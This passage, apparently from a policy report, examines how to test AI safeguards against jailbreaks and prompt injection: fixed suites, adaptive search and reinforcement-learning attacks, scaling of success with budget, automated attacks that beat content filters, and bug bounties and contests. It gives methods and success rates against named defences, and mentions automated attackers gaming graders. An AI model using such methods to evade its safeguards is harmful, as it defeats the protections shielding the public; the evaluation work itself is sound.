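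Developers also block the exact wording of jailbreaks that circulate widely. Timm and colleagues expected this, so they mostly wrote new prompts based on the ideas behind public jailbreaks. A suite that copied the public prompts word for word would mainly measure how quickly the developer finds and blocks them.

### Attacks that the suite leaves out

FAR.AI excluded every attack that searches against the live target by sending a prompt, looking at the response and revising the prompt accordingly. Such a search is affordable for a handful of prompts, but too expensive for 1,500 combinations and hundreds of requests. Some of FAR.AI's combinations include follow-up messages, but their wording is fixed in advance.

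Using a fixed set of attacks is a sensible way to save effort, but it leaves the suite weakest where regulators most need it. In the terms of an adversary specification, the suite's attacker cannot adapt. Timm and colleagues write that searching attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore the least conclusive. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although the model had no failures in FAR.AI's test.

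### Hidden tests, fresh combinations and updates

Defenders of fixed suites answer these objections with three proposals. All three help against training to the test, but none provides an attacker who adapts to the safeguard.

**Hidden tests.** MLCommons, an industry consortium that writes AI benchmarks, doesn't publish the attacks in its jailbreak benchmark or the models and instructions that make up its grader, though authorised auditors can inspect them. This secrecy makes it much harder to train a model specifically to pass the test. It also makes it harder for outsiders to investigate odd results, and there are several in the first full version, from October 2026.

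Maple and colleagues found that the share of unsafe answers across eight downloadable models rose from 11.1% without an attack to 18.7% with one. But three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether those models recognised that the requests were disguised and refused them, failed to understand them, or gave disguised answers that the grader couldn't read.

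The grader is also a source of error. On a set of answers labelled by people, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those error rates can't both hold for the benchmark as a whole, because a grader that flags 37.9% of safe answers would report at least 37.9% of all answers as unsafe, even if every one were safe. Its error rates on the benchmark's own answers must have been different, and nobody has published them. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as precise, and they withhold each model's results for individual types of harm until they can give margins of error.

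A set of attacks is also hard to keep secret once it has been used. The developer of a hosted model receives every prompt the tester sends and could pick out the test from its records. FAR.AI gave the affected companies its full results so that they could fix the weaknesses. This was responsible, but those attacks are no longer a fair test of those companies' models. A regulator therefore needs a supply of new tests.

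FAR.AI can draw 1,000 new combinations for each test, and the possible combinations are far too many for a developer to memorise. A developer can still train on combinations of the same 67 building blocks. If that makes the model resist all of them, the improvement is real, and FAR.AI encourages this use of its method. But the model may be no better against a building block that isn't on the list.

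A regulator could check whether a safeguard works only on published attacks by keeping some of the building blocks for attacks secret. Suppose that a model resists all 1,000 combinations of published blocks but fails on 60 out of 1,000 that include a secret one. The developer has probably trained the model to resist the published blocks, and the regulator should give the first result little weight. If the two results are close, the safeguard is more likely to work on unfamiliar attacks of roughly the same kind.

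**Regular updates.** FAR.AI plans to test each major new model and to revise the standard as attacks and defences change. It will have to work quickly, because it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-July and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. Gray Swan, a company that runs jailbreaking contests, already has results for the newer model in its public record of safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It keeps its test items private and takes new attacks from the contests, so its tests can include techniques that outsiders invented recently. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Even at the lower rate, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries, if the tries were independent.

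Every update to the suite makes results harder to compare over time. In an early version of the MLCommons benchmark, attacks raised the share of unsafe answers by 19.8 percentage points, compared with 7.6 in the latest version. Maple and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that models have become safer, because the models, requests, attacks and grader all changed. A regulator that replaces its suite should run the old and new versions on the same models at least once. Otherwise a developer could take credit for a better score that came from an easier test, or blame a worse score on the new test.

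## Testing against attackers who adapt to the defence

Unlike a fixed test suite, an adaptive evaluation includes an attacker who learns from the system's responses. But the result depends on how skilled the testers are, what they know and when they stop, so a rule has to specify all three before the test begins.

### What happened to image classifiers

Researchers learned to test against adaptive attackers by working on software that labels pictures. An attacker can make this software mistake a cat for a truck by changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers published many defences, which usually did well in their designers' own tests. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting altered pictures. A year later Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explained why many other defences had looked strong. Standard attacks measure how each small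 change to a picture affects the software's answer, and these defences disrupted that measurement without fixing the software's errors. Attackers who found another way to measure the effect could still exploit those errors.

By 2020, designers knew that they should test each defence with attacks tailored to it. That year, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences whose designers had tried to do this. Even a careful designer would struggle to think of a new attack on a defence they had just built to withstand every attack they could think of.

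Nasr and colleagues, who include Carlini and Tramèr, argue that research on chatbots has since neglected these lessons. Designers test against old jailbreak prompts, or against general-purpose attack programs that they give little computing power and don't adapt to the defence. Programs that need little computing power break the defences of image classifiers better than any person can, so a rule for those classifiers could come close to naming the program to test with. Against chatbots, however, such programs are slow and need a lot of computing power, and expert humans regularly outdo them.

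### Twelve defences, attacked again

MetaSecAlign was one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. Its designers had reported that a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time.

| How the defence works | Name | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markings to the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
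| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tried |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Puts a separate filter around the model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | About 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel | Over 80% |
| | MELON | 95% |

They used four kinds of attacker, with different access and budgets:

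- *Gradient* attacks need the model's weights. Nasr and colleagues used one only against RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time, and they consider such attacks unreliable against language models.
- *Reinforcement learning* trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. It saw the defended system's outputs and a score, and had 32 sessions of five tries each for every target.
- In a *search* attack, a language model revises the more promising of its earlier attempts. It had up to 800 queries per scenario.
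- *Human contestants*, more than 500 of them, competed for $20,000 in prizes. They broke every challenge.

These percentages are not success rates against commercial chatbots. Of the 12 defences, Nasr and colleagues tested ten against prompt injection and only two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks. They also showed the search attacker each filter's confidence score, which a chatbot's user wouldn't normally see. But the contestants, who didn't know whether a defence was present, still produced hundreds of successful attacks on the filters.

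Nasr and colleagues' data also give a rough idea of how much effort some of these defences add. These are the results of the search attack against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, working as an assistant with tools:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
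| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The fixed attack never got past MELON or PIGuard, so a test that used it alone would have given both a perfect score. The search attack got past both, but PIGuard raised the median number of queries it needed from 13 to 46, not counting the 29% of scenarios in which the attack never succeeded. PIGuard also nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed. Even 46 queries takes very little effort, and all seven defences would fail under a rule that gave the attacker any realistic budget.

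### Learning, or just trying again

More rounds give an attacker both more tries and more chances to learn, which are separate fields in an adversary specification.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested AI attackers against AI defenders in 21 invented office tasks, such as assessing a paper or sorting support tickets. The attacker controlled part of the text that the defender read and tried to make the defender leak a secret or reach a wrong decision. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both sides, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, but the defender did not.

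| Defender | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

More tries alone might explain the increase, so Jain and colleagues also ran three of the tasks with an attacker that had no memory. It got the same 15 tries but won none of its 36 contests, while the attacker with a memory won 13 of 36. The samples are small, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

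Learning from earlier attempts doesn't always help an attacker. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini (2026)* describes an automated attacker that had ten turns to jailbreak a model and could see its earlier attempts. It did no better than an attacker that repeated its first turn ten times, probably because the first turn was already good. In those experiments, a single turn succeeded about 20% of the time. Ten independent tries at that rate would succeed 89% of the time, so learning could add little. Learning matters much more when the first try almost never works, as in the office tasks.

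Fixed attacks now rarely work against the best-protected models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models (2026)* tested the two models with automated attacks using 7,826 harmful requests. Both models blocked nearly all the fixed disguises, and most of the attacks that still worked were adaptive ones that revised their prompts over several rounds. Similarly, FAR.AI tested 1,500 fixed combinations on Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak.

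An attacker's success also depends on whether the defender remembers earlier rounds. In a further experiment by Jain and colleagues, the attacker won 57% of contests against defenders that started afresh each round and 31% against defenders that kept the whole conversation. When they rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation, its success rate fell to 15%. A chatbot user can open a new chat, where the model doesn't remember earlier attempts, so a specification should state whether the attacker may do this. A developer can reduce that advantage by tracking suspicious requests across chats.

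Testers will mostly have to run a new adaptive test on each model, because attacks that succeed against one model usually fail against others. Jain and colleagues found that replaying a successful attack sequence worked 67% of the time against the same model but only 12% of the time against a different one.

### How success grows with the budget

Several researchers have tried to describe how success depends on budget for the simplest attacker, who makes many independent attempts and learns nothing from them.

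If every request were equally hard, the share still unanswered would shrink by the same factor with each try. In practice the easy requests go first and the hard ones remain, so progress slows. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this by assuming that the chance of success per try varies between requests according to a *Beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If *S(N)* is the share of harmful requests answered at least once within *N* tries, then for large *N*

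$$1 - S(N) \approx C\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

The constants *C* and *α* depend on the attack, the model, the judge and the list of requests. Each tenfold increase in tries multiplies the unanswered share by the same factor, 10 to the power of −*α*. For example, if an attack gets answers to 40% of requests within 100 tries and *α* is 0.3, the unanswered share halves with each tenfold increase, from 60% at 100 tries to 30% at 1,000 and 15% at 10,000.

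Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack did worse than another on the first try but was ahead by the fifteenth. A rule that compares safeguards after a single try may therefore rank them wrongly for an attacker who gets 50 tries.

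Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the formula. In tests on five small open models, *α* rose slowly with the number of tries, so a forecast that holds it fixed will underestimate a persistent attacker. If *α* in the example rose from 0.3 to 0.5 after the first 1,000 tries, 9.5% of requests would remain unanswered at 10,000 tries instead of 15%. Biroli's own model predicted results at 10,000 tries from data on 100 or fewer, so long forecasts can work for this kind of attacker. But neither paper's formula covers attackers who learn, and Biroli explicitly excludes them.

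The success rate of an attacker who learns can stay flat for a long time and then jump. When Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel with reinforcement learning, the attacker made almost no progress early in its training, then found a few prompts that partly worked and improved quickly. A tester who stopped early and extrapolated from the results would have predicted that the defence would hold.

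A success rate that levels off can also mislead, because a different attacker may still break the remaining scenarios. The search attack usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and with its full 800 it broke 69% of the 29 scenarios that human contestants also attempted. Together, the contestants broke all 29. In the office tasks, the success rate was still rising when the 15 rounds ran out.

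A developer can reasonably use a fitted curve to decide how much testing to pay for, but shouldn't use it to claim that a safeguard would survive a larger budget than anyone has tried. If a rule specifies an attacker with 50,000 queries, the testers need at least that many.

### Expert hours and automated attackers

In tests that sought help with biological misuse, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took 10 minutes to jailbreak one system and more than seven hours to jailbreak a later one. The jailbreaks worked about equally well, on 98% and 89% of requests. But the experts used a publicly known weakness to break the earlier system and had to develop a new attack for the later one. The first jailbreak was therefore quick partly because the weakness was already public.

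The UK AI Security Institute found differences almost as large between systems of the same period. One provider's model took 30 minutes to break and another's took five hours. On a single model, biological requests took five hours and other harmful requests took 10 minutes. A rule that requires "five hours of expert effort" therefore has to name the kind of request, or developers will protect one area and report the figure for that area. A regulator also cannot assume that more capable models resist attack better. In a public contest, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted.

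By 2026, the safeguards against hacking requests were harder to break on at least one system. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. That is close to the earlier figure for biology, though the two tests involved different systems and perhaps different standards of success. Davies, who leads the team, calls the time needed to break a system a "pretty rough metric". The team also keeps learning, so it may get more done in an hour in 2026 than it did in 2025.

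Automation makes hours of expert effort even harder to interpret. The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts ask a chatbot for help with anthrax. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. The time experts spend on such a job depends heavily on how good the program is.

AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from February 2026, shows how much a program can reduce the human effort an attack requires. People had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen requests and answers, with only one complete success. AISI then attacked them with a fully automated method whose only feedback is whether the filter blocks each request.

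| Target | Queries | Cost of running the attack | Average score on new harmful biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5%, or 68% with some further prompting |
| OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5 | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% |

The score measures how many specific technical details the answers contained. Without the attack, the average for Anthropic's system was 0%.

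The $330 covers only running the attack. The institute spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The testers' accounts were also exempt from bans. Suppose the filter had flagged half of the 660,000 queries, the developer closed each account after 50 flagged requests, and each new account cost $20. The attacker would have needed 6,600 accounts, raising the bill from $330 to more than $132,000. The institute recommends that developers also watch for suspicious patterns across many requests, because improving the filter alone may not stop this kind of attack. Both companies have since added protections against it.

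Attack programs also improve when general AI models do. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms (2026)* tested several models as attackers and found that defenders resist less often as the attacking model gets stronger. The strongest attacker was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An adaptive attack broke six of 80 scenarios within 25 queries, compared with two for an existing attack program. Six in 80 isn't many, but 25 queries cost almost nothing. A rule should therefore require testers to use the strongest attacking models available at the time of the test. Some of those models will refuse to write attacks, so the testers may need versions that don't refuse. Jain and colleagues list such refusals as a limit on their own results.

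### Setting the terms of the test

A rule could set out an adaptive test as follows. The figures are invented.

| What the rule must settle | Example |
|---|---|
| What the testers know | The design of every safeguard, but not the filter's training data |
| Access | The public programming interface, with accounts that the developer may flag but not close |
| Budget | 80 hours for each of two people, $20,000 for tools and queries, and at most 800,000 queries |
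| When to stop | At the first universal jailbreak that works on 75% of a secret list of requests, or when the budget runs out |
| Who attacks | Five teams that the regulator picks from an approved list, at the developer's expense |
| Calibration | Each team first attacks three reference systems |

Testers' knowledge of a defence can change the result considerably. The search attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when it knew exactly how the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of any defence in the system.

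Testers should have the same access as the specified attacker, except where they would waste time on obstacles that a real attacker could pay to get round. The main example is account bans, which testers can handle as Clymer and colleagues do, by adding the cost of regaining access to the total cost of the attack.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes broader access than this. Government testers in both countries tried several early versions of the company's filters, before and after release. This helps a developer find and fix weaknesses, but it makes a pass mark harder to apply. If the developer repairs the filter after 60 hours of testing, the repaired version is still untested, so the count of hours should restart from zero.

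The testers should use their whole budget unless they break the system first. A developer that could end the test at any time would end it while the results were good. Stopping once the results settle down would also be a bad rule for an adaptive attack, because a search can look settled just before it succeeds. That rule makes sense for tests that estimate an average, and the UK AI Security Institute has published a tool called optstop that applies it.

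A person also has to read the answers scored as successful before the result is accepted. Nasr and colleagues checked every apparent success by hand, because their automated attackers sometimes learned to score well without carrying out the attack.

The most common objection to adaptive testing is that it measures the testers as much as the safeguard. The human contest provides plenty of evidence for this. Three people attempted all 29 of the scenarios that the search attack also faced. The best of them broke 75%, the search attack broke 69%, and the other two people broke fewer than that. In one challenge, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 24% of the time with the PromptGuard filter in place and 9% of the time without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The gap more likely arose because different people submitted different numbers of attempts.

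If the developer chooses the testers, it has a reason to choose weak ones. If the regulator chooses a single team, the result may depend on that team's luck or habits. Using several independent teams reduces both problems, especially if they work in different ways. The evidence doesn't clearly show how much they help. Jain and colleagues found that three AI attackers together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. But the three had three times the budget, and no two of their successful inputs were identical, so the combined figure is the sum of their successes. The contestants who together broke every scenario also made many more attempts than any one of them. A fairer comparison would give several teams the same total budget as one team.

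A failed attack may mean that the safeguard is strong or that the testers are weak. To tell these apart, each team can first attack systems whose strength the regulator already knows. In Nasr and colleagues' tests of GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time with no defence, so a score of 0% with a defence would not have shown that the defence worked. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time on the undefended model and 47% with Spotlighting, which suggests that Spotlighting helped. With Protect AI it succeeded 81% of the time, which suggests no benefit.

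An easy reference system can only screen out incompetent testers. A team that breaks a weak filter in an hour might still lack the skill to break a good one, so the reference systems should include at least one that took strong teams several days to break. The regulator also has to keep the solutions secret and replace any system whose solution leaks.

Calibration makes results from different years somewhat easier to compare. If a team takes twice as long as earlier teams did on the same reference systems, the regulator can count its 80 hours on the new safeguard as roughly 40 of theirs. This correction is crude, and it assumes that a team slow on old systems will be equally slow on new ones.

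In the example, five teams of two would spend a total of 800 hours on the main test. At the institute's top rate for staff below senior leadership, £145,000 a year or roughly £76 an hour, their wages would come to about £61,000. Commercial testers could easily cost several times as much, since some of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies. That is still a small sum for a leading developer, but it would be a heavy burden on a small one. There may also not be enough skilled people to repeat the test for every update. A rule could require the main test only for new models and major changes to the safeguards, and a fixed suite of tests for other updates.

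Each team should report its hours, queries and spending, the AI tools it used, and any attack methods it already had. If teams didn't report existing methods, one that started with a finished attack program could report spending $330 on an attack that took months to develop.

Suppose that three of the five teams break the filter, after 12, 30 and 65 hours, and the other two use all 80 hours without success. Nobody can calculate the average time without knowing how long the other two would have needed, but the median is 65 hours regardless. The filter has failed if the rule requires it to hold for 80 hours against two professionals. If the rule requires only ten hours, the filter held against all five teams. Treating the teams as a random sample, the regulator could say with 95% confidence that no more than 45% of such teams would break the filter within ten hours.

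## Bug bounties and public attack contests

In an adaptive evaluation, somebody chooses the testers and decides how long they work. In a bug bounty, the developer offers a payment for breaking a safeguard, and anyone who thinks the payment is worth the effort can try, deciding for themselves how long to work.

Software companies have long paid for reports of security flaws, but AI companies started paying for jailbreaks much later. In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic was starting to test such a process with HackerOne, which runs bounties for other organisations.

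### What the terms decide

A bounty's terms exclude many attackers and attacks, even though they don't specify the attacker's skill, time or money. People must apply to join Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which has no end date, and the company decides whom to accept. Entrants attack its Constitutional Classifiers, and only jailbreaks that yield detailed information about biological threats are in scope. To qualify, a jailbreak must be new and work across a set of harmful questions that Anthropic provides. Anthropic sets the reward at its discretion, up to $35,000, based on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Entrants sign a confidentiality agreement and can't publish a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has fixed the problem.

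Companies run separate bounties for ordinary software flaws, and these can pay much more. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its rewards for such flaws to as much as $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026). That figure doesn't indicate the price of a jailbreak. OpenAI also has a public bounty for safety problems, such as ways to hijack its AI agents, but that bounty excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also excludes them from its bounty for flaws in its code and infrastructure. Developers can usually repair the specific cause of a software flaw, but they may only be able to make a jailbreak harder to find.

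### What an unclaimed prize shows

Economists argue that bounties measure security as well as improve it. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, argued that the cost of breaking into a system is a good measure of its security, and that buyers could use it to compare products. Schechter also proposed a market in which the software's producer offers testers a reward that changes over time. Suppose the reward starts at $1,000 and rises by $1,000 a week. If somebody claims it at $12,000, the producer knows roughly what it costs to buy a vulnerability. A tester who finds one early could wait for a higher reward, but somebody else might claim it first. Ozment, in *Bug Auctions*, therefore treats the market as an auction and uses auction theory to improve its design.

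If nobody claims the reward, that is evidence that a break costs more than the reward. The evidence is good only if skilled people know about the offer, can take part, and would rather have the reward than sell or use what they find.

Even then, the cost of a break may be well below the reward. A person who wants to make money will try only if

$$\text{chance of winning} \times \text{reward} > \text{cost of trying}.$$

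Suppose someone's time is worth $100 an hour and they expect a jailbreak to take 100 hours, so trying would cost them $10,000. The attempt may fail, or a rival may win first. If they put their chance of winning a $25,000 prize at one in five, the prize is worth only $5,000 to them, and they won't try. The prize may therefore go unclaimed even though a jailbreak would have cost $10,000.

Who could enter also matters. Suppose a developer invites 50 qualified people to compete for $25,000, each works for 40 hours, and nobody wins. If they are a random sample of people with those qualifications, the developer can state with 95% confidence that at most about 6% of such people would succeed in 40 hours. This upper limit depends on the number of people who tried, not the size of the prize. If only 23 of the 50 did the work, it rises to 12%.

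Suppose the developer offers the same $25,000 to anyone for a year, and again nobody wins. This offer can reach people the developer would never have thought to invite, and entrants can use any tools that appear during the year. But the developer can't calculate a success rate, because it doesn't know how many people tried. It learns only that the skilled people who knew of the offer either failed, thought the attempt wasn't worth $25,000, or had a better use for what they found. This weaker evidence about price is more useful after release, when the attackers really could be anyone, but a rule that gives the attacker 40 hours needs the first kind of evidence.

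### Anthropic's two tests of its classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually full figures for two programs in which outsiders tried to break its Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first, an invitation-only bounty. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results of the second, a public challenge.

| | Invitation-only bounty | Public challenge |
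|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | Seven days, in February 2025 |
| Participants | 405 invited, 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and another on the borderline |

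The bounty tested a prototype that blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic couldn't have released it. Entrants knew how the system was built. They submitted 113 reports, but none described an attack that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

These results don't show that the prototype was stronger than the system in the public challenge. One of the challenge's 339 participants found an undisputed universal jailbreak. If the same proportion of the bounty's 183 entrants could have broken the prototype, there would still have been about a 58% chance that none of them did.

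The public challenge also shows how much a null result depends on when the test ends. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh days. If Anthropic had planned a five-day challenge, it would have reported about 339 attackers and no break.

Anthropic points out that its challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the filters unchanged all week and did not investigate users who kept setting them off, as it normally could.

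Based on the figures in the table, the bounty paid about $20 per hour of work and the challenge about $15. Few professional testers would work for that, so many participants presumably took part for the interest or the reputation. This gives the developer cheap testing but weakens the economic argument. People who attack a system for fun don't stop when the expected reward falls below their costs, and their failure isn't evidence of what a professional would charge.

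Participants also exploited weaknesses in the grading. In the most successful bounty reports, they mostly reworded harmful questions until the questions were nearly harmless, or drew out very long answers that happened to include some of the details the grader checked for. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software error that let a little more text through after the filter flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this as a break of the filter. A rule should count it, because a real attacker would have found the answers just as useful.

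The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. The bounty did pay for partial success, which is why Anthropic paid out $95,000 although nobody won. But Willison's objection applies to the headline result that no one found a universal jailbreak, since Sharma and colleagues also report that nine submissions got substantial answers to more than six of the ten questions.

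Anthropic has since repeated the exercise with a newer version of the filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) reports that in more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no attack got fully detailed answers to all eight questions.

### OpenAI's biology prizes

OpenAI has revealed much less about its results. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get ChatGPT agent to answer ten biology and chemistry questions with one universal jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several jailbreaks. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes two months later. In April 2026, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions and covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, an OpenAI app.

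In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned these campaigns into a permanent private programme and doubled the top prize to $50,000, for GPT-5.5 as well as the new GPT-5.6. The prize for GPT-5.5 may have risen because nobody had claimed the lower one, as would happen in Schechter's market, or because OpenAI wanted more applicants. OpenAI didn't disclose in the announcement whether anyone had won, how many people had taken part or how long they had worked, so the increase supports no conclusion about GPT-5.5's safeguards.

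Winning also required more than a criminal would need to do. From GPT-5 on, a single prompt had to work on every question from a fresh chat "without prompting moderation", meaning without setting off OpenAI's checks. Someone who got all the answers but needed three prompts and lost two accounts would have failed the challenge.

### Fable 5, before and after release

Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours attacking it in a bug bounty and found no universal jailbreak, SecurityWeek reported. But the Amazon researchers' jailbreak, which led to the model's suspension within days of its release, didn't have to be universal to alarm the government. A bounty limited to universal jailbreaks may miss a narrower one that a regulator considers serious.

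Two other public claims led to a similar disagreement. Kovacs reports that after a researcher published what looked like a break, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The second claim came from 0DIN, a bounty programme that buys jailbreaks for many companies' models and ran its whole catalogue against Fable 5. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 known jailbreaks worked on the first day, compared with 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. Hall doesn't specify what the 11 unblocked, and 0DIN sells testing tools, so it gains from showing that models are weak. The downward trend is more informative than the count, though the suspension cut short the test of Fable 5.

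When Fable 5 returned on July 1, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get the model to help with hacking, as Poireault reported. Anthropic invited reports of "potential cyber jailbreaks", without requiring them to be universal, and proposed a scale for grading their severity. This programme better matches the kind of jailbreak that had caused the suspension. However, the announcement mentioned no reward, and without one, nobody could infer from a lack of reports how much it costs to find a jailbreak.

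### Contests

A bounty pays only for a break that meets its conditions, but a contest usually pays whoever does best, so somebody wins even when every safeguard holds up well. The useful evidence from a contest is how long the breaks took and how many people managed them.

Gray Swan has run contests on its Arena platform since September 2024. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Fortune that contestants in the first one could jailbreak models from every vendor. Contestants jailbroke some open Chinese models within minutes, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models usually within about a day, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. A regulator looking for qualified testers would probably have missed the best performer on the original platform, a lawyer from Melbourne.

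Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on October 20, 2026 with its largest contest so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the start-up Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes. The contest covered prompt injection through web pages and forum posts, so the results will be little evidence of whether an AI agent's own user could jailbreak it.

Fredrikson also said that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the best systems, because attacks on agents take more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. About 15,000 people belong to the Arena's online community, but Gray Swan has had to work to keep them interested. If fewer capable people enter, more prizes will go unclaimed even if safeguards don't improve. A regulator comparing results from different years therefore needs to know how many people seriously tried.

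### Attackers who won't enter

The people a safeguard is meant to stop are unlikely to enter a bounty. Applicants to OpenAI's programmes give their name, affiliation and experience. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes anyone who is on a US sanctions list or lives in a country under US sanctions. A state-backed team has no use for a $50,000 bounty, and a criminal gang may expect to make more by using a jailbreak than by reporting it.

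These absences matter less if honest entrants have the same skills and tools, but they may not. Anthropic intends Fable 5's filters to block hacking, red-teaming and bug-bounty work, so an honest entrant who relies on a model like this will get less help than a criminal using a downloaded model with its refusals removed.

Some honest researchers will also stay away, because a confidentiality agreement would stop them from taking public credit for a jailbreak or telling users about it. They can instead publish it or sell it to a rival programme such as 0DIN, and either choice leaves the company's own prize unclaimed.

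A higher reward would attract some of these people, but probably not all of them. HackerOne worked with researchers from MIT and Harvard to model the market for unknown software flaws. In *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, HackerOne concluded that price alone doesn't control this market, and that rewarding better tools for finding flaws is a more efficient way to use up attackers' stock of them. HackerOne makes money from bounties, so its finding that they have limits is more credible. If the same is true of jailbreaks, a regulator might get more from funding shared attack tools than from doubling a prize.

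### Reports written by AI

AI tools have made it easy to write a plausible report of a flaw that doesn't exist. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub, a site where programmers share code, split its bounty into public and private schemes in July 2026. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) links Google's freeze of its bounty for open-source software to a similar flood of AI-generated reports. Anthropic may close AI-written reports of software flaws unless the sender has confirmed the flaw and shown that it works.

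Jailbreak bounties should cope better, because a developer can run a submitted prompt on its list of questions and discard it automatically if it fails. A program graded submissions to Anthropic's public challenge, which involved more than 300,000 chats. The program returned a refusal instead of a grade for about 1% of submissions, and for 10% on one question, but participants could usually run it again. Prompts that pass the automated grading are harder to assess, because people then have to decide whether the answers would really help an attacker.

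### Legal protection for outside testers

Someone who tries to jailbreak a commercial model usually breaks its terms of use and could lose their account or face a lawsuit. Companies reduce this risk with a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules.

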